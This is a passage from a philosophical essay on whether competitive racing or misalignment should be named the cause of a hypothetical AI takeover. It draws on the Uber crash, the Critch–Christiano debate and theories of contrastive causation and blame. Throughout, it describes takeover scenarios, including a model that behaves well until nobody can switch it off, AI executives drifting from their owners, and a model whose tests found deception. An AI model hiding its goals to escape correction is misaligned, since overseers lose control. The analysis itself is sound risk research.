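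The structural view also includes the factual assumption that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. This assumption is false in the takeover story, where, by stipulation, one company's caution would have prevented the takeover.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, builds this assumption into a definition. It defines a harm as structural if it comes from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and no single change to one person's behavior, one system's goals or one system's safeguards would have been enough to stop it. Aligning the company's model would have prevented the takeover, so the takeover was not a structural harm, even though it would not have happened without the race. If a rival had been about to release an equally dangerous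 model, however, aligning the first model would have achieved little, and the same takeover would count as structural. The classification therefore depends on what a rival would have done, which may remain unknown.

Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that would reduce them, and they expect many real cases to fit more than one category. Their paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment partly because reducing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily create. This is a reason for a developer to work on misalignment, but it isn't evidence that misalignment is the more important cause.

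### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. They write that commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of self-driving cars. Investigators then found that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that more and better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the risk also required changing the pressures on them.

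The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, finished its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after their article. The report supports parts of this account and complicates others.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The commentators who blamed the car's perception were therefore partly right.

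Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own brake on. In the simulations, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's system could also brake, but Uber had designed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency. It detected this one 1.2 seconds before impact, when even the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. Because that was still true after the wait, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

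The NTSB gives technical reasons for both decisions. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and Uber said it had added the delay because of false alarms. These reasons are compatible with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, since braking hard for no reason is embarrassing as well as dangerous. But they make it less clear that the pressure passes the contrast test, because engineers under less pressure might also have turned off Volvo's brake to avoid the interference. On the other hand, when Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on. A less hurried company might have made this change before the fatal crash.

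The NTSB's probable cause was neither the software nor the pressure. It was the car's human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate safety culture, which led to poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against their losing concentration
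- The pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests

Most of these explanations answer different questions about the same crash:

| Why did the car hit her rather than... | A natural answer |
|---|---|
| stop because the operator saw her? | The operator was watching a show |
| stop by itself? | Volvo's brake was off, and Uber's system recognised the danger too late |
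| stop because a second operator saw her? | Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one |

The pressure to impress would explain the engineers' earlier choice to turn off Volvo's brake rather than make it work with their own system.

The contrast test gives no reason to call the operator's distraction the probable cause and the rest contributing factors. The NTSB may have ranked them this way because she broke a clear rule that night, much as the professor did by taking a pen. But it addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, regulators or the association of state motor vehicle administrators. Operators will sometimes stop paying attention, so the NTSB concentrated on the arrangements that had made safety depend on one operator.

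### Critch and Christiano

The takeover story is closer to a 2021 argument between two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano. It began with Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes several ways AI could destroy humanity without any one person or system being the cause.

In his first story, companies buy software that automates management. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so nearly every industry does. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and they give people such cheap and plentiful goods that nobody can make a legal case against them. They aim, roughly, to maximise production. By the time people are sure that this aim conflicts with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water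 and oxygen that people need.

Critch then changes the details, but humanity still dies out. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate and governments demand better reports from the companies. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the stories, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going.

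Critch's stories are a little like the contrast test. He changes who does what, and the outcome stays the same. He does not include a version in which the systems are reliably aligned with their owners, which was the subject of Christiano's objection.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and compete, but would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders, who presumably need oxygen to survive. Its automated chief executive would tell the board about any catastrophe it saw coming. Christiano concluded that the systems in the stories were misaligned in the ordinary way.

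Critch replied by describing how a company might get there. At first its automated chief executive is well but not perfectly aligned, and the directors meet with it regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the executive to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards can't reach an agreement. Critch therefore saw this as a failure of bargaining. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a paradigm case of misalignment.

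Part of this dispute is about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned", but he was happy to adopt Christiano's "misaligned". Much of the rest comes from their choice of contrast. Critch compares the disaster with a world in which the boards agree to slow down and keep meeting their chief executives, while Christiano compares it with one in which the companies compete just as hard but their systems do what the owners want. They could both be right. In the terms of the earlier causal model, Critch has described a case in which competitive pressure also causes the misalignment, so he and Christiano are naming different causes in the same causal chain.

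Shortly afterwards, Christiano published a failure story, which he presented as a failure of alignment. Rohin Shah, the first author of the later DeepMind paper, thought it was very similar to Critch's, which presented the problem more as a failure of coordination. Shah said, and Critch agreed, that the story would no longer seem very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe. On this view, both failures are but-for causes of the disaster. Shah still guessed that additional technical research would do more good if it went into alignment. That is a claim about where effort is most useful, so it is consistent with treating both failures as causes.

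### Would aligned systems have been enough?

Choosing a contrast does not settle whether there would still have been a disaster if every AI system had been well aligned with its own users but competition had been just as fierce.

Christiano thought it unlikely, because looking after people costs so little that competitors who neglect them gain only a slight advantage. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share would have fallen by about half. The loss is smaller if an owner's growth rate is proportional to the fraction they reinvest. The second owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and their share falls by about 31%.

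Critch thought that small advantages could matter much more early on. He imagined two competing cultures, both of which want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group emerges that cares more about efficiency, and it makes that culture more productive. The other culture has to copy it or fall behind. Each step is too small to alarm regulators, but the steps add up. He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but if we do the same with 0.9999, the result is practically zero. (This is only an illustration, since small failures of alignment need not multiply in this way.)

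Carl Shulman thought a few great powers could force a slowdown, much as they have avoided nuclear war, if AI advisers were honest enough to warn leaders that everyone was about to die. He expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the risk. But he also said that competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, so in his account both misalignment and competition are causes.

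Another participant offered a possible counterexample in which two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation, persuade their leaders in good faith that this is wise, and end up in a war neither side wanted. Shulman doubted that leaders would give such complete control to systems that could not even forecast the danger. Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI power.

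Alignment could also fail to prevent a disaster because people misuse the aligned AI, a problem that has little to do with bargaining. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk.

If Christiano and Shulman are right, aligned systems in Critch's stories would have competed without destroying anyone, so misalignment passes the contrast test. Misalignment fails the test if aligned systems would have ended in disaster anyway, in which case only changing the competition would have helped. Settling this requires knowing how each alternative would have turned out, which a better definition of "cause" would not provide. Critch suggested using the Shapley value to define "mostly because of", but calculating it requires the same knowledge.

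### Racing and misalignment in recent reports

Several works from 2025 and 2026 discuss both racing and misalignment without naming either as the root cause of the other, but they classify competition differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls race dynamics a "risk amplifier" that can make many kinds of failure worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists competitive deployment alongside misalignment, harmful use and organizational failure as distinct pathways that can interact.

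*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, treats competitive dynamics as a risk in their own right. One anonymous expert expected market forces to push firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a less cynical mechanism, in which firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to faster rivals, and firms have too little incentive to invest because many of the possible harms fall on other people.

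Misalignment and the rushed release play the same part in the takeover story's equation, so calling the race an "amplifier" could easily mislead. The word suggests that misalignment is the real source of the danger and the race only increases it, but we could just as well call misalignment the amplifier. The name suits the race better when we consider many risks together, because the race can also worsen misuse and ordinary mistakes.

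### What the word "accident" implies

The division into accidents and misuse that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised is still common, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The AI researcher David Krueger dislikes it for a different reason. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; x-risk is short for existential risk), he objects that "accident" absolves developers of responsibility by making a disaster sound unforeseeable, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who wanted the disaster to happen. He thinks most developers who took such a risk would be somewhat selfish, and willing to accept some danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

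Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more like an excuse than "accident" did, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who blamed developers would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

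Other readers had examples on both sides. President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. In road safety, however, people are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, would probably have sided with Krueger. The title page of the NTSB's report on the Uber crash reads "Highway Accident Report", but in a statement attached to the report he wrote that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable.

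The word "accident" seems to imply a contrast, either with deliberate harm or with negligence. Shah has deliberate harm in mind, so a developer can cause an accident through gross negligence. Krueger contrasts accidents with negligence, so calling something an accident clears the developer. Even in a classification of risks, the word need not be an excuse, since *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends better accountability for unintentional harms. Writers who want to avoid the argument could say "unintended" and state separately whether the developer was careless.

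### One developer or the whole industry

Krueger's worry suggests another way contrasts can differ. We can ask why one developer failed rather than another, or why an industry has many failures rather than few.

Less than five months before the Tempe crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two, and that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. These facts help explain why Uber rather than Cruise had a crash like this. Market pressure explains it less well, because Cruise presumably faced that too, and on Lipton's rule a cause both companies share can't explain the difference between them. If we ask instead why companies were testing unfinished cars on public roads with so few safeguards, market pressure is a much better answer, along with weak regulation.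 In June 2019, by the NTSB's count, 21 states had no rules about such tests.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who used the example of Willie Sutton and the priest, made a similar point about structural explanation. Suppose a teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it because she wrote the best essay. Her essay explains why she got the A rather than a classmate, but we need the teacher's rule to explain why only one student got an A. If Mary had written a worse essay, someone else would have got it. Similarly, if the race made it nearly certain that some company would release a misaligned model, the faults of the company that did so explain only why it was that company.

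Epidemiologists draw the same distinction. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, separates the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its incidence, the rate at which new cases occur in a population. Doctors naturally ask about individual cases because, as Marmot points out in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, their training teaches them to put the individual patient first. According to *Historical perspective*, an article on the social determinants of disease, the epidemiologist Syme thought that most research in his field was about why one member of a group fell ill and another did not, and that it neglected why one group had more illness than another.

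Rose explains that comparing the sick with the healthy can hide an important cause of disease. If everyone in a population has the same harmful exposure, the comparison will only show who was more susceptible. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, for example, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease.

Competitive pressure may be hard to detect for the same reason. If all the leading AI developers are racing, comparing those that have serious failures with those that don't will tend to point to careless managers, poor training methods or bad luck, and not to the race, even if the race is responsible for most of the failures. To find its effect, we would have to compare the whole industry with a less competitive one, or with itself at a less competitive time. A takeover would happen only once, so it has no incidence rate to study, but researchers could make this comparison for smaller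 failures, such as releases that a company later has to withdraw.

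## Whether one contrast is privileged

People who disagree about the cause of the takeover could settle their disagreement if one of their two questions were the right one to ask. If we ought to compare the takeover with a cautious deployment, then the race caused it, and anyone who names misalignment has answered the wrong question. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose a contrast, though not with AI in mind, and their proposals often give different answers in this case.

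### Whoever asks the question

The most permissive proposal is that neither contrast is privileged. On Schaffer's account, people with different background expectations ask different questions, and each question has its own contrasts. Van Fraassen likewise treats the contrast class as part of the question. Hitchcock considers it an advantage of his theory that we don't have to single out one privileged alternative. The regulator who asks about a cautious deployment and the engineer who asks about an aligned one are therefore both asking good questions.

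Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, credits Lipton with the point that we choose which contrast to explain, but whether a given event makes the difference is then an objective matter. The regulator can choose a cautious deployment as the contrast, but the facts then determine whether misalignment made the difference.

McDonald reaches a similar view in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*. In her example, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water a plant, but he eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:15, and the tearoom, twenty minutes' walk away, has biscuits only during the same period. If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, the Prince had to choose between the two, and his eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt. If we allow that he could have done both, his eating biscuits did not cause it to wilt.

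McDonald argues that causation is always relative to a *modal profile*, a choice of what to hold fixed and what to let vary. No profile is uniquely correct, but once we have chosen one, what causes what is not up to us. The regulator holds the model's goals fixed and lets the company's hurry vary, and the engineer does the reverse.

This proposal doesn't help people who have to agree on a question. After a near miss, for example, the members of an official inquiry would have to decide what to investigate before hearing any evidence, and being told that the answer depends on what they ask would not help them decide.

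McDonnell disagrees that all contexts are equal. He starts by asking how different an event could have been and still be the same event. Tests of causation give trivial results if any change is allowed, or if none is. He privileges a strict standard that considers only an event's intrinsic features (those it has apart from its relations to other things), and he uses it to say which events are causally connected regardless of context. But this standard doesn't favor either of our two questions. There would have been no takeover of any kind without the race, and the same is true of the misalignment, so both are causally connected to the takeover.

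### The normal course of events

Peter Menzies, Ned Hall and Hitchcock have proposed comparing what happened with the default, or normal, course of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hart and Honoré's work on causation in the law. More recently, *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023) based a theory of causation on a prior distinction between default states and the events that depart from them.

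In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) defines the default as what we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes. It is usually a state that lasts until something disturbs it. He calls departures from it *deviant*. As a rule of thumb, temporary events and human actions that require bodily movement are deviant.

In one of his examples, Assassin poisons Victim's coffee. Bodyguard has an antidote but does not give it to Victim, who dies. Victim would have lived if either Assassin or Bodyguard had acted differently, yet only the poisoning seems to explain the death by itself.

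Hitchcock accounts for this by putting each factor in its default state while leaving the other as it was. Without the poison, Victim lives, the default outcome. Without the antidote, Victim dies, because the poison is still in the coffee. Here a default leads to a deviant outcome, so the story about the antidote must have left something out. Hitchcock calls a causal story *self-contained* if defaults in it lead only to defaults. He thinks that in such a story we are strongly inclined to call something a cause exactly when the outcome depended on it. Bodyguard's inaction has only a *parasitic* connection with the death, and Hitchcock takes no position on whether that is genuine causation.

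The takeover has the same structure, since it needed both a misaligned model and a rushed release. If we take "no takeover" as the default outcome, the result depends on what else we consider normal:

| Normal release | Normal model | Which factor gives a self-contained story? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Aligned | Both |
| Rushed | Aligned | Misalignment |
| Slow | Misaligned | The race |
| Rushed | Misaligned | Neither |

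If companies normally rush, misalignment corresponds to the poison and caution to the antidote that nobody gave. If models are normally misaligned, the race corresponds to the poison and good alignment work to the missing antidote. If both rushing and misalignment are normal, Hitchcock's principle yields no verdict on either.

All four rows are somewhat plausible descriptions of the AI industry. Racing looks normal to an economist, who expects companies with close rivals to hurry until a law or an agreement stops them. But releasing a model, unlike waiting, is an action, so the release is the deviant event by Hitchcock's rule of thumb. Companies also don't always rush, since OpenAI shelved a finished model in 2026.

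Hitchcock's remarks about life and death suggest why people might disagree about the model. In everyday thinking, a person stays alive unless something kills them, so being alive is the default. A physiologist, who knows how much work the body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default. Similarly, a customer expects a product to do what its makers intended and sees misalignment as a fault, but an alignment researcher may think a powerful model ends up with the intended goals only if somebody works very hard to instill them.

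"Normal" can also mean either usual or proper. If every company had a policy of testing thoroughly and broke it whenever a rival came close, rushing would be usual but improper. A court could take the company's legal duty as its standard, but an engineer or a historian wouldn't have to.

Lipton's more basic objection is that normal things often cause other things. Pneumonia can be the cause of one elderly man's death even though many elderly people die of it. Lipton makes the same point about the famine in India and about another of Hart and Honoré's examples, in which a man with an ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips because she is asking why he is ill at some times rather than others, while his doctor blames the ulcer because the doctor is asking why he is ill when other people are not. Neither has to find the cause abnormal. Likewise, a race that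 everyone in the industry takes for granted could still explain why a company released its model too soon.

McDonald, citing Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017), adds that building norms into causation gives an implausible account of how people make causal judgments. Norms could influence those judgments in a simpler way. The commentary *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* suggests that people are more likely to think of a possibility if they consider it good or right, even when they believe it is very improbable. That would explain why "They should have waited" comes to mind so readily after a disaster, but it would not show that waiting is the correct comparison.

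### What could really have happened

Some philosophers require a causal model to include only *serious possibilities*. McDonald lists Woodward, Hitchcock, and Blanchard and Schaffer among those who have stated this requirement. It helps explain which absences we treat as causes. If a gardener fails to water some plants and they die, we blame the gardener's failure, although the plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them. Blanchard and Schaffer explain this by saying that nobody takes seriously the possibility of the Queen watering them.

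If nobody could have built an aligned model in time, the requirement that a contrast be a serious possibility counts against "rather than an aligned deployment" as a contrast for the takeover. An aligned model would then be as remote a possibility as the Queen watering someone's plants. The company could still have kept its model in the laboratory, so a cautious deployment would remain a serious possibility, and the race would be the cause worth naming.

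The reverse could also be true. Suppose alignment needed only a few more weeks of work with known methods, but lenders would have shut the company down if it had missed the release date. An aligned model would then have been a more serious possibility than a delay.

"Serious" is hard to define. McDonald argues that if every real possibility counts, the requirement excludes nothing. If only likely possibilities count, we need to know how likely an aligned model was, which depends on the group of models we consider. The chance might be high among all the models that companies have released and close to zero among those able to take over the world. If "serious" means "normal", the requirement relies on defaults again and has the same problems.

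Feasibility is probably the most useful reading here, because people can investigate whether anyone knew how to align a model of this kind and whether the company had the staff and computing power. But feasibility depends on the date. It may have been too late to build an aligned model by the day of the release, though there may have been plenty of time two years earlier.

This reading also has the uncomfortable result that the harder alignment is, the less seriously we take the alternative of an aligned model, and so the less we cite misalignment as a cause. A company that set out to build something nobody knew how to align could then say that misalignment was only a background condition. The proper reply is that not building the model was a serious possibility. It is therefore fair to ask why there was a takeover rather than no model and no takeover, and neither of our two contrasts raises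 that question.

Misalignment still passes the contrast test when nobody could have aligned the model. The requirement concerns only which true claims are worth our attention.

### The most similar history

Lipton observes that people tend to choose contrasts whose histories resemble what actually happened, often because they are asking why two apparently similar cases turned out differently. Choosing a similar contrast makes the answer more selective, since the two histories share most of their causes and, by Lipton's difference condition, shared causes don't explain the contrast. Lipton is describing what people do, but we could turn his observation into a rule that the best contrast is the one that shares the most history with the actual events.

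The rule seems to favour a cautious deployment. Suppose the company finishes training the model in March and releases it in May, and people can still switch it off until July. A cautious deployment can match the actual history exactly until May, but an aligned deployment has to differ from it before the end of March, because the model acquires its goals in training.

Lipton's discussion of a road accident gives some support for treating earlier and later events differently. A careless driver runs over a man, who dies. If a falling tree had already badly injured him, we say that the driver killed him, even if he would have survived the accident without the earlier injury. If the tree instead hits him on the way to the hospital, we don't say that the driver killed him. Lipton suggests that when we judge whether something made an effect more likely, we take as given everything that came before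 it, but only the normal course of events afterwards.

By this standard, the rushed release clearly made a takeover more likely, because the misaligned model already existed. To judge the misalignment, we go back to March and ask what would normally have followed. If companies normally test for six months and tests normally find misaligned goals, the misalignment alone added little risk, and the sudden rush is like the tree that falls later. If companies normally rush, the misalignment added a lot. The order of events is therefore a reason to blame the race only if we also assume that rushing was abnormal.

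The rule has a worse problem if we apply it strictly, because there is nearly always a later point when things could have gone differently. In June, an engineer might have noticed something odd in the model's records and switched the model off. That history shares more with the actual one than a cautious deployment does, and contrasting the two would make the engineer's failure to look the cause of the takeover. Taken to its limit, the rule picks the last chance anyone had to prevent the takeover, much like the habit Mill noticed of calling the latest condition the cause.

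It may not even identify the race as the cause. For the pressure to have been low in May, the rivals would have had to be further behind, so their work would have had to go differently for months. A history in which the board just decides to wait, with its rivals as close as ever, diverges from actual history later. Relative to that history, the board's decision caused the takeover, and the race was part of the background.

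"Similar" can also mean similar in appearance. The aligned and misaligned models are released on the same day and do equally good work, and the misaligned one behaves well until nobody can switch it off. Until July, an outsider would therefore see no difference between the actual history and an aligned deployment. If people ask contrastive questions because they are puzzled that two apparently similar cases ended differently, the contrast with an aligned deployment is the one most likely to puzzle an outsider.

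### What someone can change

A more practical proposal is to choose the contrast that shows questioners what they can do. This fits Woodward's idea that a causal claim should specify what would happen if we changed the cause to a particular alternative. Broadbent also points out that people need to select causes to predict and manipulate events, as well as to explain them and assign blame.

It makes sense for a regulator to ask why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, because a regulator can make companies test for longer but can't retrain their models. An alignment researcher can develop better training methods but has no say over release dates, so it is more useful for them to ask why there was a takeover rather than an aligned deployment. Neither has any reason to give up their question for the other's.

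The proposal works less well for people with more power. The company's board sets both the release date and the budget for alignment research, so it can learn from both questions. The proposal works badly for people who find it convenient to claim that they are powerless. It would give a chief executive who says that nobody can stop the race a reason not to ask about it, even though the company could have delayed its own release whatever its rivals did.

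We also can't identify causes in general with what someone can control, because a drought can cause a famine even though no government can make it rain. Lipton treats Hart and Honoré's theory as an improvement on earlier views of this kind. Since a takeover is by definition lasting, nobody could do anything about it afterwards, so the contrasts can be useful only to people trying to prevent one.

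To prevent an outcome, people need causal claims that hold in more than one case. McDonald illustrates this with a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory whose paint chips are all scarlet or cyan. In the yard, a chip's red color causes the pigeon to peck, because every red chip there is scarlet. Elsewhere this claim would mislead, since the pigeon would ignore other shades of red. McDonald cites evidence that people prefer causal claims they can apply in many situations without keeping track of unusual background facts.

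The claim that rushed releases cause takeovers is a better general guide when most powerful models are misaligned, because it then holds for many companies. Likewise, the claim that misaligned models cause takeovers is a better guide when most companies rush, since it then holds for many models. This matches two rows of the table about defaults, but the reason is practical and doesn't require norms to be part of causation.

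### Do the proposals agree?

In the original story, they do not:

| How to choose the contrast | Contrast it favours | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| By the question someone asks | Either | Who is asking |
| By what is normal | Either, both or neither | What counts as normal in the industry |
| By what was seriously possible | Both, if both were feasible | Whether anyone could have aligned the model, or waited, in time |
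| By shared history | Cautious deployment, if we ignore later chances to stop | When each alternative branches off |
| By what someone can change | Cautious for a regulator, aligned for an alignment researcher | What powers the person has |

The proposals agree more if we assume that models this capable always turn out misaligned, that nobody can correct this before the release date, and that companies normally test for six months. The rush is then abnormal, while a misaligned model is what we would expect. An aligned model was not a serious possibility, and a cautious deployment shares more history with what happened than an aligned model would. Even an alignment researcher could have done nothing in time except ask the company to wait. The most permissive proposal therefore allows the contrast "rather than a cautious deployment", and all the others favour it.

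Suppose instead that companies routinely align such models, and this company made a careless mistake in training. All the companies release their models in a hurry, and none could survive a delay. A hurried release of an aligned model is then the normal course, and it was also the only serious alternative. The company, and most people who advise it, could have improved the training. These considerations all favour "rather than an aligned deployment". Shared history still favours a cautious deployment, because training comes before release however easy alignment is.

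The choice therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is and how avoidable the race is, the same questions that already divided writers on AI risk. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible has good reason to treat the race as the cause, while someone who thinks competition is unstoppable has good reason to choose misalignment. If they argue only about which contrast is correct, they are likely to miss that they disagree about these underlying questions.

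### Not every contrast will do

Some contrasts are better than others. McDonald shows that if we allowed every physically possible alternative as a contrast, almost everything would be a direct cause of everything that came after it. In 1932 someone parked a car in the suburbs of Seattle. If that car had instead travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan in 2019 and exploded in the right place, it would have killed the first person with COVID-19 before the virus spread. Relative to this alternative, parking the car was a direct cause of the pandemic.

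Although no single contrast is right for everyone, some are no use for anyone's purposes. The wormhole is one example. Another is asking why there was a takeover rather than a deployment in which a meteorite destroyed the company's data centre on the first morning. It is true that there was a takeover because no meteorite fell, but that answer helps neither the regulator nor the engineer.

A question with a false presupposition has a different fault, and it is faulty whatever the asker's purpose. If six months of testing would only have delayed the takeover, a regulator who asks why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment should withdraw the question, even if she has good reasons to be interested in release dates. She should ask instead why the takeover happened in July rather than the following January.

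The engineer's question can rest on a false assumption too. Suppose investigators found that the model had the intended goals when the company released it, and that hackers changed them a week later. The question "Why did the company release a misaligned model rather than an aligned one?" would then have no answer, because the company did release an aligned one. The engineer could still ask why the model was so easy to alter, or why the hackers could reach it, but a flaw in the original training would not explain where the dangerous goals came from.

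## From the selected cause to blame

Suppose everyone agrees to compare the takeover with a cautious deployment, so that the race counts as the cause. This doesn't yet show that anyone is to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge people morally responsible for their behaviour is, roughly, to credit them with certain powers and capacities and to think that the behaviour arose in the right way from their use of these. Competitive pressure has no such powers or capacities, and neither does misalignment, which is a fact about a model's goals. To blame somebody, we have to connect one of these causes with a person or organisation that could have acted differently.

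### Giving in to the pressure

The earlier equation R = P implies that the company rushes whenever the pressure is high, but it leaves out the fact that somebody had to approve the model's release. We can add a variable D, which is 1 if the company's leaders would give in to high pressure and 0 if they would resist it, and replace the equation with R = P × D.

In the story, the pressure is high (P = 1) and the company gives in to it (D = 1). If we change D to 0 and leave the pressure and the model's goals alone, we get a cautious deployment, in which the company releases the model slowly and no takeover follows. So giving in rather than resisting caused a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, and so did high rather than low pressure. When we ask why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, we therefore select the decision to give in to the race as well as the race itself.

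A chief executive who says "The race made this happen" names the one of these two causes that isn't a person. A critic can draw a further contrast by asking why this developer rushed its model out when another developer under equal pressure held back. On Lipton's rule, the pressure can't explain the difference, because both developers faced it. The explanation has to be something that sets this developer apart, such as its leaders' priorities, which gives the critic somebody to blame.

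"Equal pressure" is a hard condition to meet, though. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with rivals close behind, but its tests had already found deception, while the company in the story had found nothing. A fair comparison needs a developer with similar rivals, finances and warnings. There may be no such developer, in which case the critic has to imagine one, and the company will probably object that the imagined developer is unrealistically virtuous.

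### When pressure is an excuse

Most people accept that pressure sometimes excuses what someone does. Björnsson and Persson, in *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility*, explain why with two bank robberies. In one, the robbers threaten to dump rotten vegetables on the windscreen of a clerk's car. In the other, they threaten to kill her and some customers. She hands over the money both times. It makes sense to mention her decision when explaining the bank's loss in the first case, but hardly in the second, because almost anyone would hand over the money under a death threat. She also seems much less responsible for the loss in the second.

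Björnsson and Persson generalise this into the *Explanation Hypothesis*. It concerns a person's *motivational structure*, meaning their priorities, values, desires and habits. People hold someone responsible for an outcome to the extent that they think three conditions hold:

- Motives of this kind commonly help to explain outcomes of this kind.
- Motives of this kind tend to change in the right way when we hold people responsible for such outcomes.
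- In this case, the person's motives were a significant part of the explanation.

What people find significant depends on what they want to explain and what they take for granted, so judgments of responsibility can shift much as causal selection does. The hypothesis describes how people judge, not how they should. *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments* uses it to explain why experiments on responsibility have had such varied results.

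On this account, pressure excuses a developer to the extent that almost any ordinary developer would have given in to it. A company whose lenders would have closed it within a week is more like the clerk facing a gun, and one that feared losing a little market share is more like the clerk facing the vegetables. Even the first company has a weaker excuse than the clerk, because she gave up only the bank's money and did so to save lives.

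A developer can also be responsible for the pressure it is under. We don't blame a driver for a crash if a sudden brain haemorrhage slowed her reflexes, but we do if she set off knowing that drink had slowed them. Similarly, a company that borrowed heavily against a promised release date may have no room for delay by May, but it is responsible for that because it chose to borrow on those terms.

Other people may share the blame. Björnsson and Persson observe that we tend to hold the person who starts a joint effort more responsible than those who join in, so the first company to cut its testing might seem more to blame than the ones that followed. They also imagine a police officer who watches a thief snatch a purse and does nothing because she is on her coffee break. She seems responsible for the loss, as an ordinary bystander does not, because protecting the public is her job. A safety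 regulator that watched the race and did nothing would seem responsible for the same reason. When we focus on either the officer or the thief, we tend to overlook the other, but both can be responsible.

The law has a narrower rule for passing blame along a chain of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act can break the chain between a defendant's act and the harm if, among other things, the later act is highly culpable, nobody coerced it, and the defendant did not supply the motive for it. Suppose someone sued a rival company for adding to the pressure on a developer by announcing an early release. The rival could argue that nobody coerced the developer into rushing, but its announcement supplied part of the developer's motive, so it may not meet the last condition. The claimant would also have to show that the rival breached a duty merely by competing.

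### Luck and the engineer's question

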